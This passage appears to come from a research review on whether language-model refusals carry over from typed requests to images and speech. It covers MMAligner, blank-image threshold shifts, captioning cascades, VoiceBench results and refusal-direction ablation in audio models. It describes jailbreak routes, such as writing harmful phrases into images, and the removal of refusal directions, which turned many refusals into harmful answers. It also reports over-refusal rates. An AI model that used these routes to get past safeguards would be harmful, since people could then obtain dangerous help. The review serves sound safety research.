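For one check, they asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the typed and pictured versions of each request had the same intent. Both models rated the intent the same for nearly all the harmful pairs (97% and 98%). But the judge's instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, describe its input as the typed request and "the text part" of the pictured one, and the harmful phrase is in the picture. A judge that received only a question about "this goal" could not have identified the goal, so its agreement is poor evidence that the versions match. Even if the judges did see the pictures,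 the check would show that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini could interpret them, not that LLaVA could.

The other check is more useful because it is based on the tested models' answers. GPT-5.4-mini was given the original typed request and a non-refusal answer to the pictured version, and it classified the answer as fully addressing the request, partly addressing it or off-topic.

| Model | Fully addressed (%) | Partly addressed (%) | Off-topic (%) |
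|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.19 | 11.86 | 16.10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 25.00 | 68.75 | 6.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.77 | 27.91 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 79.76 | 15.48 | 4.76 |

Zhang and colleagues add the first two columns and conclude that the models recognised the intent in 83% to 98% of cases. This is generous, since a partial answer only had to engage with the topic or give related material. Just a quarter of LLaVA-NeXT's answers supplied the requested content.

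The samples also seem to be small. The paper describes the check as covering every unrefused answer, which would be between about 490 and 970 per model based on the refusal rates. But the percentages are what samples of 118, 16, 86 and 84 answers would produce. LLaVA-NeXT's sample would then include 4 full answers and 11 partial ones.

A bigger problem is that MMAligner contains two incompatible sets of refusal rates. In the first experiment, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 reportedly refuses only 6 of 972 pictured requests. In a later one, it refuses 196 (25.39%) of 772 requests taken from the same 972. The average across the four models rises from 25.9% to 38.1%. LLaVA-NeXT's later rate of 29.15% is almost the same as its original rate for typed requests. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two sets.

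Their instructions for judging refusals add to the uncertainty, because an answer that only describes the picture counts as a refusal. Misunderstanding requests could therefore raise a model's refusal rate.

The checks indicate that Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision often understood the pictured request well enough to answer it, so misunderstanding can't explain all of their lost refusals. But they don't establish that the whole 31.61-point fall is a failure to refuse.

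### An empty picture can change the answer

MMAligner's comparison both moves the harmful phrase out of the typed text and adds an image to the input. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the image by leaving the typed request intact and attaching a plain white rectangle.

The study tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each model received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. The harmless requests make it possible to tell whether a model has become worse at recognising harm or has become more or less willing to refuse requests of any kind.

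The researchers measured this willingness with a threshold from signal detection theory. If a model refuses a share *H* of the harmful requests and a share *F* of the harmless ones, the threshold is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower threshold means more refusals overall. One version of LLaVA-1.5, labelled "Clean", refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones as text, which puts its threshold at about 0.26. With the white rectangle, the rates fell to 29.3% and 4.8%, and the threshold rose to about 1.11.

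The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the models that became stricter, went from refusing 40.0% of the harmless requests to 74.1%. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings, while filler text of the same length usually had a smaller or opposite effect.

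This could explain part of MMAligner's result, though how much probably varies by model. The LLaVA version above lost 32.5 points on harmful requests from a blank image alone, but MMAligner tested a different version. The comparison is closer for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that a blank image lowered the model's refusal rate from 90.7% to 85.2%. That drop is 5.5 points, compared with 32.2 in MMAligner, so most of the drop in MMAligner probably came from moving the phrase.

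### Written words draw more refusals than pictures of the same harm

Li and colleagues combined each of 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions and three kinds of typed text: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. With the fixed instruction, only the image can reveal the harm. The table gives the share of inputs that each of the ten models refused.

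| Model | Harmful request typed, no image (%) | Harmful words in image, fixed instruction (%) | Harmful picture, fixed instruction (%) | Harmful picture, unrelated harmless question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 17.5 |
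| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 | 3.5 |

The average refusal rate was 92.6% for typed requests, 87.5% for words in an image and 65.3% for harmful pictures. All ten models refused words in images more often than harmful pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that the models read the words and then apply refusals learned from text, which would make an end-to-end model behave somewhat like one with text recognition built in.

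The lower rate for pictures is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues recorded whether a model refused or complied, not whether its answer was harmful. A model that mistook the activity for something innocent and listed steps for that would count as complying. GLM-4.1V's 10.4% may therefore reflect poor recognition, weak refusal or both.

Words written in an image used to be more dangerous than generated pictures. In the 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B's average attack success rate on the eight openly harmful topics rose from 11.4% for typed questions to 16.1% with a generated picture and 55.2% with the phrase written in the image. These figures measure attack success in one old model, so they aren't directly comparable with refusal rates in ten newer ones. Still, most of the newer models refuse written words in an image almost as often as typed requests. LLaVA may also have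 done less harm with generated pictures because it was too weak to recognise what they showed.

The last column of the table shows over-refusal, since the typed questions are harmless and unrelated to the image. The models refused between 0.9% and 6.1% of these questions without an image, and between 10.6% and 59.9% when the image contained harmful words. Someone who asks an ordinary question about a screenshot could be refused if the screenshot happens to contain an offensive message.

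Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends primarily on the typed text, not the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this incorrect, citing their blank-image results. The teams may disagree partly because they chose different requests. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, which most of their models refused about 90% of the time or more, with or without an image. These requests are probably so far from a model's threshold for refusal that a modest shift changes few answers. Many requests in the blank-image study were harmless but sounded risky, and the largest change occurred among these. Li and colleagues' own results also show that an image can matter when the typed text is harmless, since harmful words in the image made every model refuse more of the unrelated questions. The typed text may determine whether a model refuses when that text is blatantly harmful, but it isn't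 safe to assume this for all requests.

### When neither half looks harmful

In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 3,801 pairs of images and typed text. They graded the image and the text separately, on three levels, by how openly each reveals the harm. At the most open level, the image contains harmful objects and explanatory words. At the middle level it contains harmful objects without words, and at the most hidden level it is entirely neutral. When the typed text looks harmless, the three image levels correspond closely to written words, a harmful picture and a harmful combination.

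With harmless-looking text, 93% of answers were relevant for the most openly harmful images, compared with 50.8% for neutral ones. Shi and colleagues describe this as a "semantic blind spot" in which models fail both to detect the danger and to interpret the question correctly. They suggest that harmful pictures with harmless-looking text may be more useful to an attacker, since the model can still interpret the request well enough to give a relevant answer.

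The right response to the combined requests can also be unclear, because two harmless-looking inputs usually have an innocent reading. For fraud, for instance, Shi and colleagues paired pictures of elderly people with text about building trust, which a care worker might send. Four annotators checked every pair, but the collection has no matched harmless pairs, so we can't tell from it whether a model that refuses more of these requests is safer or just overcautious.

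Commercial models varied widely on the full collection, which also includes openly harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 11.9% of the pairs, o4-mini to 15.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 34.4%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, was close to Claude at 11.3%, while DeepSeek-VL2 reached 55.6%. The collection has no text-only version of the requests, so these figures measure overall safety with images, not how well refusal carries over from text.

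### Turning the picture back into text

If a model refuses a typed request but not a pictured one, an obvious fix is to describe the picture in words so the model can refuse it as text. Gou and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. The model first answers using the picture, and the system checks that answer for harmful content. If it finds any, the model writes a caption of the picture and answers again from the caption and the typed question alone. The model therefore works end to end most of the time and becomes a cascade only when its first answer looks dangerous.

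Zhang and colleagues included this method in their MMAligner tests, where it worked well on requests written out in an image. They tested four models on 22 such requests each, and total refusals rose from 7 to 55 out of 88.

Captioning did not help on the 772 pictured requests from MM-SafetyBench. The average refusal rate went from 38.1% to 35.8%, rising for Qwen2.5-VL and falling for the other three models. This may be because the caption instructions covered the main objects, scenes, colours and visible actions, but not any words in the picture. When an image consists of writing, the captioner has little else to describe, but when a phrase appears below a scene, it can describe the scene and leave out the phrase that makes the request harmful. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is likely, and it suggests that a cascade for images needs text recognition as well as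 a captioner.

Captioning also lowered the average share of answers that a guard model judged harmless, from 77% to 53%. That figure is somewhat doubtful because Llama 3.2 Vision with captioning reportedly refused 55.1% of the requests but gave harmless answers to only 46.4%, and a refusal should normally count as harmless. The extra steps added an average of about seven seconds per request, which would be a serious delay in a live conversation.

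Adding a safety instruction to the prompt was more effective in the same tests. AdaShield, a method that chooses such instructions from a prepared set, brought the average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench to 73.6%. It relies on the model recognising the harm in the picture, whereas captioning needs to recover the request as text.

### Safety training with and without images

MMAligner trains a model so that harmful pictured requests produce internal activations like those that already lead to refusal. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on 200 of the matched requests, together with harmless examples. The average refusal rate on the other 772 requests rose to 99.8%. On a small set of harmless image questions, the refusal rate rose by no more than 1.7 points in any model.

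However, those 772 requests closely resemble the training examples. On a separate collection of everyday safety problems, refusals rose from 23.75% to 75%. Some of the apparent refusals may also be descriptions of the picture. In one of the paper's examples, the trained LLaVA-NeXT responds to a harmful request by describing the security camera in the image, which would count as a refusal under the judging instructions. That answer is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model identified the request as one to refuse.

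For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained only the projector on the same 200 examples. The average refusal rate reached 70.8%, although general performance suffered. The backbone was unchanged, so a large part of the improvement must have come from how the projector passed the image to it.

Training on text alone would take less work, because developers already have large collections of written safety examples. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried using a text-only model, SafeLM-1.7B, as a teacher for a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The teacher's initial training had included safety material throughout. The student generated replies to written safety prompts, and at each step training moved its probabilities for the next piece of text towards the teacher's. Training left the student's vision encoder unchanged.

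However, the student had also received image-based safety training. Shang and colleagues started from a version already trained on VLGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe image requests, and kept using VLGuard while training the student with the teacher. On harmful VLGuard requests, the attack success rate was 0% for both this student and a model given only the VLGuard training, compared with 47.96% for the original model.

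When the researchers trained both models further on harmless science questions, the attack success rate rose to 33.26% for the model with only VLGuard training and to 8.82% for the one with the text-only teacher. The model with the teacher also scored 74.5% on a test of reading text in images, compared with 75.5% for the original model and 64.6% for the model with only VLGuard training.

These results are good evidence that lessons in text can make a model's refusals of image requests last longer under further training, at least for the one student and one kind of further training tested. They don't show that text alone can create those refusals, since image-based training had already brought the attack success rate to zero. Testing that would require training a student with the text-only teacher and no VLGuard examples.

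## Does an end-to-end speech model behave differently from a speech recogniser plus the same text model?

On simple tasks where the words contain the answer, one end-to-end speech model behaves almost exactly like a speech recogniser feeding the same text model. But the two designs don't reliably refuse at similar rates. In the closest comparison, a cascade refused 98% of harmful spoken requests, while an end-to-end model with the same backbone refused 11%.

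Most comparisons of the two designs can't isolate the effect of the design, because the cascade and the end-to-end model contain different text models. In tests by Billa, Ultravox, an open end-to-end speech model from Fixie AI, answered 70.5% of spoken common-sense questions correctly, while a cascade of Whisper and the text model Qwen2.5-7B answered 79.3%. Ultravox is built on a different text model, Llama 3.1 8B. When Billa put that model in the cascade, the two systems' error rates became statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that the cascade's lead came from its text model rather than from using a transcript.

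### When the words are enough

Billa calls this method matched-backbone testing. It starts from a measure of how much the sound adds to the words. Let *A* be the audio, *T* the recogniser's transcript and *Y* the right answer. The mutual information *I*(*A*;*Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. The extra information in the sound is then

*I*(*A*;*Y*) − *I*(*T*;*Y*).

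Suppose half the clips in a collection are sarcastic, so each clip's label carries one bit of information. If the transcript provides 0.2 bits of that and the recording provides 0.7, the sound adds 0.5 bits. This difference can't be negative, because the recogniser makes the transcript from the recording. A task is text-sufficient when the difference is close to zero. Identifying the topic of a news story is text-sufficient, but detecting sarcasm usually isn't.

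According to Billa's cascade equivalence hypothesis, an end-to-end model and a cascade with the same backbone should give the same answer to every question in a text-sufficient task, even when that answer is wrong. This doesn't strictly follow from the definition, because a difference of zero means that the transcript contains everything a system needs, and two systems with the same information can still use it differently.

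Billa sorted the tasks by type rather than measuring the bits for each one. As a check, Billa compared two cascades with recognisers of different quality and found that the cascades agreed almost completely on the text-sufficient tasks. This shows that those tasks tolerate transcription errors, but it can't show that the sound adds nothing, since neither text model received any sound.

### Measuring agreement

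Two systems can have the same accuracy but get different questions right, so Billa compared their answers one by one. Cohen's kappa measures how often two systems agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

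Suppose an end-to-end model and a cascade each label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Both label the same 40 sentences positive and the same 37 negative. Only the end-to-end model labels another 10 positive, and only the cascade labels the remaining 13 positive. They agree on 77 sentences, so *p*ₒ is 0.77. The end-to-end model labels 50 sentences positive and the cascade 53, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.53 + 0.50 × 0.47 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54.

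Billa found that same value for Qwen2-Audio on film-review sentiment. Ultravox agreed more closely with its matched cascade, at 0.75 on sentiment, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.93 on news topics. With four equally common topics, 0.93 would mean that the two systems gave the same answer about 95 times in 100. On emotion and sarcasm, where the voice matters, Ultravox's agreement fell to 0.52 and 0.55, as the hypothesis predicts.

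The errors are better evidence of a shared process than the correct answers are. When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct, so those mistakes came from the text model's reasoning.

Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, works differently from a cascade, but the comparison may have used the wrong text model. Billa's cascade used Qwen2-7B, whereas *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists Qwen2-Audio's text model as the older Qwen-7B, and Yang and colleagues also used a version of Qwen-7B as its text model. Billa's results are consistent with a mismatch, since switching to the supposedly matched cascade raised Ultravox's agreement on common-sense questions from 0.65 to 0.78 but lowered Qwen2-Audio's on sentiment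 from 0.62 to 0.54. Qwen2-Audio's low agreement may therefore reflect a difference in text models as well as in design.

### The transcript inside the model

The transcript that Billa found inside the speech models was incomplete. Billa read it with the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into the nearest vocabulary words. In Ultravox, almost nothing readable appeared in the first half of the network. By layer 31, 34% of the decoded words and word fragments matched the true transcript. One passage was decoded as "the House of Commons in July" where the true transcript contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992". Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23%, and its decoded text was more fragmented.

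Billa tested whether this rough text was enough to answer from by giving Ultravox's version to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox about as closely as the Whisper cascade did (κ = 0.94). On sentiment, κ was only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the Whisper cascade. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

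A safety check on the internal transcript could therefore probably detect that a request concerned poison, but it might not be able to distinguish a speaker who wanted to make it from one who wanted to avoid it.

Billa then removed the parts of the activations that predicted the words, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3% on every task in both models. Removing an equally large random part lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 points. Billa takes this as proof that the models need their internal text to answer. The drop seems too large for that to be the only cause, though, because a model guessing among four topics would still score about 25%. Billa also kept removing the information while the models wrote their answers, so the procedure may have damaged their ability to write as well as their understanding of the speech.

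### Refusals with a matched backbone

Billa tested no harmful requests, so any conclusion about refusals is an inference. If the harm in a request lies entirely in its words, recognising it is a text-sufficient task, so a cascade and an end-to-end model with the same backbone should refuse the same requests. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* offers some support for this prediction. A refusal direction (a pattern in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests) found using only Qwen2.5-Omni's text backbone also worked in the full audio model.

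The inference holds only if the backbone still refuses as it did before developers trained it to handle speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that further training on harmless audio can weaken refusals, so this isn't guaranteed.

*VoiceBench* contains a direct test, although Chen and colleagues didn't design it as one. They took 520 harmful requests from the existing AdvBench collection and presented each as text and as synthetic speech. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

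| System | Text model | Refused when typed (%) | Refused when spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper cascade | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 96.54 | 98.08 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98.46 | 11.35 |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 99.23 | 98.27 |
| Whisper cascade | GPT-4o | 98.27 | 98.27 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Undisclosed | Not tested | 98.65 |

The cascade and LLaMA-Omni started from the same text model and used the same version of Whisper, the cascade as a recogniser and LLaMA-Omni as an encoder. The cascade refused 510 of the spoken requests and LLaMA-Omni refused 59. With totals that far apart, κ between their refusals could be at most 0.005. Because the two systems share a backbone, the choice of backbone can't explain this gap. LLaMA-Omni also refused 512 of the typed requests, so its training hadn't erased the refusal behaviour, but speech didn't reliably trigger it.

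Misunderstood speech could explain some of the missing refusals, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap. LLaMA-Omni scored 27.5% on a spoken four-option science quiz, barely above chance, compared with 79.3% when the questions were typed. However, it did much better on open-ended spoken questions, averaging 3.70 out of 5. *JALMBench*, which judged the content of answers instead of looking for refusal phrases, also found far more harmful answers from LLaMA-Omni in speech than in text.

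An end-to-end design can preserve refusals. DiVA, whose backbone is a slightly older Llama model, refused spoken requests as often as the cascade. The GPT-4o cascade refused 511 requests and GPT-4o-Audio refused 513, so they differed on at most 16, although they may not share exactly the same text model.

Yang and colleagues also compared models that share a backbone, but without a speech recogniser. Their text model, Qwen-7B-Chat, received the harmful questions as text, as it would in a cascade with perfect transcription. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to the spoken questions about four times as often. The older Qwen-Audio, which they list as having the same backbone, answered harmfully in 56.7% of attempts, twice as often as Qwen2-Audio.

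A cascade also has the weaknesses of its text model. Vicuna-7B, the backbone of SALMONN-7B, had little safety training. It gave harmful answers in 61.7% of attempts when it received the questions as text with an instruction to give detailed steps. SALMONN-7B did so in 52.1% of attempts when it received the questions as speech. Replacing SALMONN with a recogniser and Vicuna would probably not have made the system safer.

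Both of these comparisons date from 2024, and newer ones usually leave the backbones unmatched.

### Comparisons with different text models

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) includes harmful requests that ask a voice agent to carry out tasks with software tools, in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The requests come from an existing collection, AgentHarm, and from adaptations of it to Indian settings. Jain and colleagues converted 256 requests in English and 480 in six Indian languages to synthetic speech. They tested three end-to-end models with 7 billion parameters each and three cascades that combined Whisper with larger text models.

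| System | Refused in English (%) | Refused in Indian languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.45 | 15.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 19.72 | 4.70 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 51.78 | 2.67 |
| Whisper + Qwen3 8B | 55.97 | 46.47 |
| Whisper + Gemma 3 27B | 59.56 | 38.20 |
| Whisper + Llama 3.3 70B | 38.97 | 47.08 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that end-to-end models are less safe than cascades. In English, however, the text model alone could account for much of the gap. The three cascades used the same recogniser, but their refusal rates differed by up to 20.6 points. Kimi-Audio, an end-to-end model, refused more often than the Llama cascade and came within 4.2 points of the cascade closest to it in size.

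The prompt also affected the results, because every harmful request came with an instruction about refusing. Removing that instruction from a sample of requests cut the refusal rates of the Gemma and Llama cascades to about a quarter, while those of Kimi-Audio and the Qwen3 cascade fell only moderately. The test therefore measured both what each model refuses by default and how well it follows a safety instruction.

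On harmless English tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni put only 1.87% of its tool calls in the required format, so it would probably have failed at many of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse.

The gap in refusal rates is more consistent in the Indian languages, where every cascade refused at least 38% of the requests and no end-to-end model refused more than 15.3%. But the text models in the cascades may handle these languages better. Testing that would require comparing each end-to-end model with a matched cascade.

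*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents violated a policy in simulated calls about flights, healthcare staffing and IT support. An agent violated a policy if it skipped a required identity check, made an irreversible change without the required confirmation or misstated a rule. On average, this happened in 53% of conversations for seven cascades, 78% for three speech-to-speech systems and 63% for two hybrid systems, which take in audio directly but use a separate speech synthesiser. These figures measure how well agents follow business instructions, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent would refuse a harmful request.

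Even for business instructions, the text model seems to matter more than the design. Of two cascades that used the same speech recogniser, Nova-3, the one with GPT-5.4 violated a policy in 28% of conversations and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 73%. This 45-point difference exceeds the 25-point gap between the average cascade and the average speech-to-speech system. Some of it may reflect unfinished calls, because the GPT-5.4 system completed only 66% of its conversations, compared with 90% for the other, and an agent that stops responding has fewer chances to break a rule. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that unfinished calls may also affect their comparison of designs.

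The scoring may also have favoured cascades. The judge compared a cascade's behaviour with the transcript its text model received, but compared an audio model's behaviour with what the simulated caller meant to say. Mishearing a caller could therefore count against an audio model but not against a cascade's text model.

The closest match in *EVA-Bench* is between two systems built on Gemini 3 Flash. The model violated a policy in 61% of conversations when it worked from transcripts and 56% when it received the audio directly. The systems ran on different software and used different speech synthesisers, so the 5-point difference isn't strong evidence in favour of audio. But it gives no sign that direct audio makes Gemini worse at following instructions.

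### Noise and natural speech

Results on noise depend on the task. Billa added a background of several people talking, as loud as the speaker. On film-review sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash led a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B by 2.0 points in clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 points in the noise. The text models differ, so it is more useful to compare each system's drop from its own clean-audio score. Gemini lost 10.2 points and the cascade lost 2.6.

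Bogavelli and colleagues found the reverse. With a French accent and coffee-shop noise combined, the cascades' task completion fell by an average of 19 points, while the average for speech-to-speech systems changed by no more than 5. Their tasks depended on names and confirmation codes, where one wrong character can make the call fail. Across the seven cascades, accuracy in transcribing such details correlated strongly with task completion (*r* = 0.93). A film review can still be understood with several words wrong. The same is probably true of a plainly harmful request, since several of its words usually reveal the intent, but a request that depends on one unusual chemical name may be more like a confirmation code.

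Tests with synthetic speech can hide a cascade's tendency to answer questions that a recording doesn't answer. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2-Audio with a cascade of Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-7B, and told both systems that they could decline to answer. With synthetic speech, the cascade answered 1 of 40 unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio answered 7. With 235 different unanswerable questions about human recordings, the cascade answered 67.7% and Qwen2-Audio answered 69.8%.

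The questions had changed along with the voices, so Nesterenko and colleagues also asked the same 126 unanswerable questions about synthetic and human recordings of the same passages. The cascade answered 14 with synthetic speech and 83 with human speech. Qwen2-Audio answered 99 and 91, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The cascade's text model and questions stayed the same, so the change must have come through the transcripts. In the larger test on human recordings, for instance, Whisper transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario". It is less clear why errors like this would make the text model answer so many more of the questions.

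Declining to answer for lack of evidence isn't the same as refusing a harmful request, and this comparison didn't use the same backbone in both systems either. But it raises a problem for *VoiceBench* and *VoiceAgentBench*, since both used synthetic speech for their harmful requests. Their cascades may have refused so often partly because the recordings were easy to transcribe.

*VoiceBench* also has evidence that the effect can be smaller. On everyday questions scored out of 5, the Llama cascade averaged 4.22 with synthetic speech and 4.04 with recordings people made on their own devices. The end-to-end model VITA fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.15. The Llama cascade used a larger version of Whisper than Nesterenko and colleagues used, and ordinary questions may depend less on rare names. A cascade's refusals on real speech may therefore depend as much on the recogniser as on the text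 model.

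## What inside the model decides whether refusal carries over?

A model can keep its backbone's ability to refuse but fail to use it, as LLaMA-Omni did with spoken requests. Experiments on models' internal activations suggest that refusals of typed, spoken and pictured requests depend on many of the same mechanisms in the backbone. Researchers have raised or lowered refusals of speech, images and video using measurements of refusal taken from text alone. When a model fails to refuse, the sound or picture often hasn't triggered those mechanisms, apparently for more than one reason.

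### The refusal direction

Each layer of a model represents a request as a vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long. To find the refusal direction, researchers average these vectors over requests that the model refuses (or harmful requests), average them over requests that it answers (or harmless ones), and subtract:

*d* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀,  *r* = *d* / ‖*d*‖

Here *μ*₁ is the average for the refused or harmful requests, *μ*₀ is the other average, and ‖*d*‖ is the length of *d*. Dividing *d* by its length gives *r*, a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction of the difference. Arditi and colleagues used this method on text models in 2024, and much of the work on speech and images builds on theirs.

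Suppose a layer had only two activations, which average (5, 3) for harmful requests and (2, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8). Researchers can then do three things with the activations *x* of a new request.

| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project onto the direction | *x*·*r* | (7, 1) gives 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 |
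| Remove the direction | *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r* | (7, 1) becomes (4, −3), which projects to 0 |
| Add the direction | *x* + *kr* | With *k* = 5, (2, −2) becomes (5, 2), and its projection rises from −0.4 to 4.6 |

The average harmful request projects to 5.4 on the direction and the average harmless one to 0.4, so a request that projects to 5 looks harmful. Removing the direction deletes this evidence and keeps everything at right angles to the direction. Adding the direction moves a harmless request to where harmful ones usually are.

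A projection shows only that activations differ between the two groups. To show that a direction controls refusal, researchers have to intervene on the activations. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for such a direction: adding it should cause the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour.

### Removing the direction from audio models

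An audio model might refuse a harmful spoken request because its speech components mark the sound as something to refuse, or because its backbone processes the request much like text. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Leonardo Foo and Hung-yi Lee tested these explanations by removing a refusal direction at different points in five models.

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from public text collections and paired each with a harmless request from the same field. For example, they paired a request for malware with one about how security teams contain it. A synthetic voice read all 1,176 requests. In the main test, they calculated the directions on ten categories and tested them on the 238 pairs in the other four, so a direction that reflected only the vocabulary of particular topics would have failed.

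They measured the model's tendency to refuse from the first piece of text in its answer. Refusals usually open with words like "I'm" or "Sorry", and helpful answers with words like "Sure" or "Here". The model gives every possible opening a score *z*, and the refusal margin compares the two groups:

*G* = log(*R* / *C*)

*R* is the sum of e^*z* over the refusal openings, and *C* is the same sum over the compliant ones. A margin of 0 means the two groups are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on the harmful recordings was 6.85, which makes a refusal opening about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. When Foo and Lee removed the direction at layer 16 of the backbone's 28, the average fell to −0.25, which slightly favours complying.

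| What Foo and Lee removed from Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| One direction at the projector | −0.013 |
| Sixteen directions at the projector | −0.14 |
| One direction at layer 8 | −0.10 |
| One direction at layer 14 | −2.51 |
| One direction at layer 16 | −7.10 |
| One direction at layer 17 | −9.19 |
| One direction at layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 anywhere. The other four models also had large effects in the middle or late layers of the backbone and small ones where the audio enters it.

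The speech components still matter. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros in a small test on 16 recordings, the margin fell by 4.7. The model needs the speech to refuse it, but the projector doesn't seem to pass on a simple "refuse this" signal that a single subtraction can delete. There could still be a more complicated signal, such as one tied to particular moments in the recording.

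Foo and Lee also gave the backbone the same requests as text and calculated a second direction from the resulting activations. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 times the effect of removing the speech direction. Removing the speech direction while the model processed text had only 0.73 times the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

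This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of speech and text share internal mechanisms. The evidence that those mechanisms respond to meaning rather than wording is weaker, because the recordings repeated the written requests word for word. Foo and Lee also tried 47 paraphrased requests and still got 75% of the effect. The model may also be reusing its text mechanisms through the partial transcript that speech models form internally.

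### What the refusal margin leaves out

The change of −7.10 overstates how strongly the direction is related to harm. The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so the direction also picked up differences in phrasing. When Foo and Lee recalculated the direction using naturally written harmless requests, the change at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, about a quarter of the original. That was still much larger than the change at layer 8, which was −0.03.

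At layer 8, a projection onto the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there hardly changed the margin. The templates probably made the separation look easier than it is. A safety check might still find evidence of harm in a layer that has little direct influence on whether the model refuses.

A lower margin also doesn't always change the answer. The table shows how many of each model's original refusals turned into harmful answers after Foo and Lee removed the direction.

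| Model | Harmful requests refused at first (%) | Margin at first | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75 |
| Voxtral Mini | 60 | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0 |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, so they probably still leaned towards refusal afterwards. Foo and Lee can't confirm this because they measured the starting margins and the changes in separate runs. This explanation also wouldn't account for Audio Flamingo 3, whose margin should have ended below zero. Its figures are less reliable, though, because Foo and Lee calculated and tested its direction on the same 41 requests.

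Three more synthetic voices gave the same contrast between layer 16 and the projector, but Foo and Lee didn't test human recordings.

### An early explanation for images

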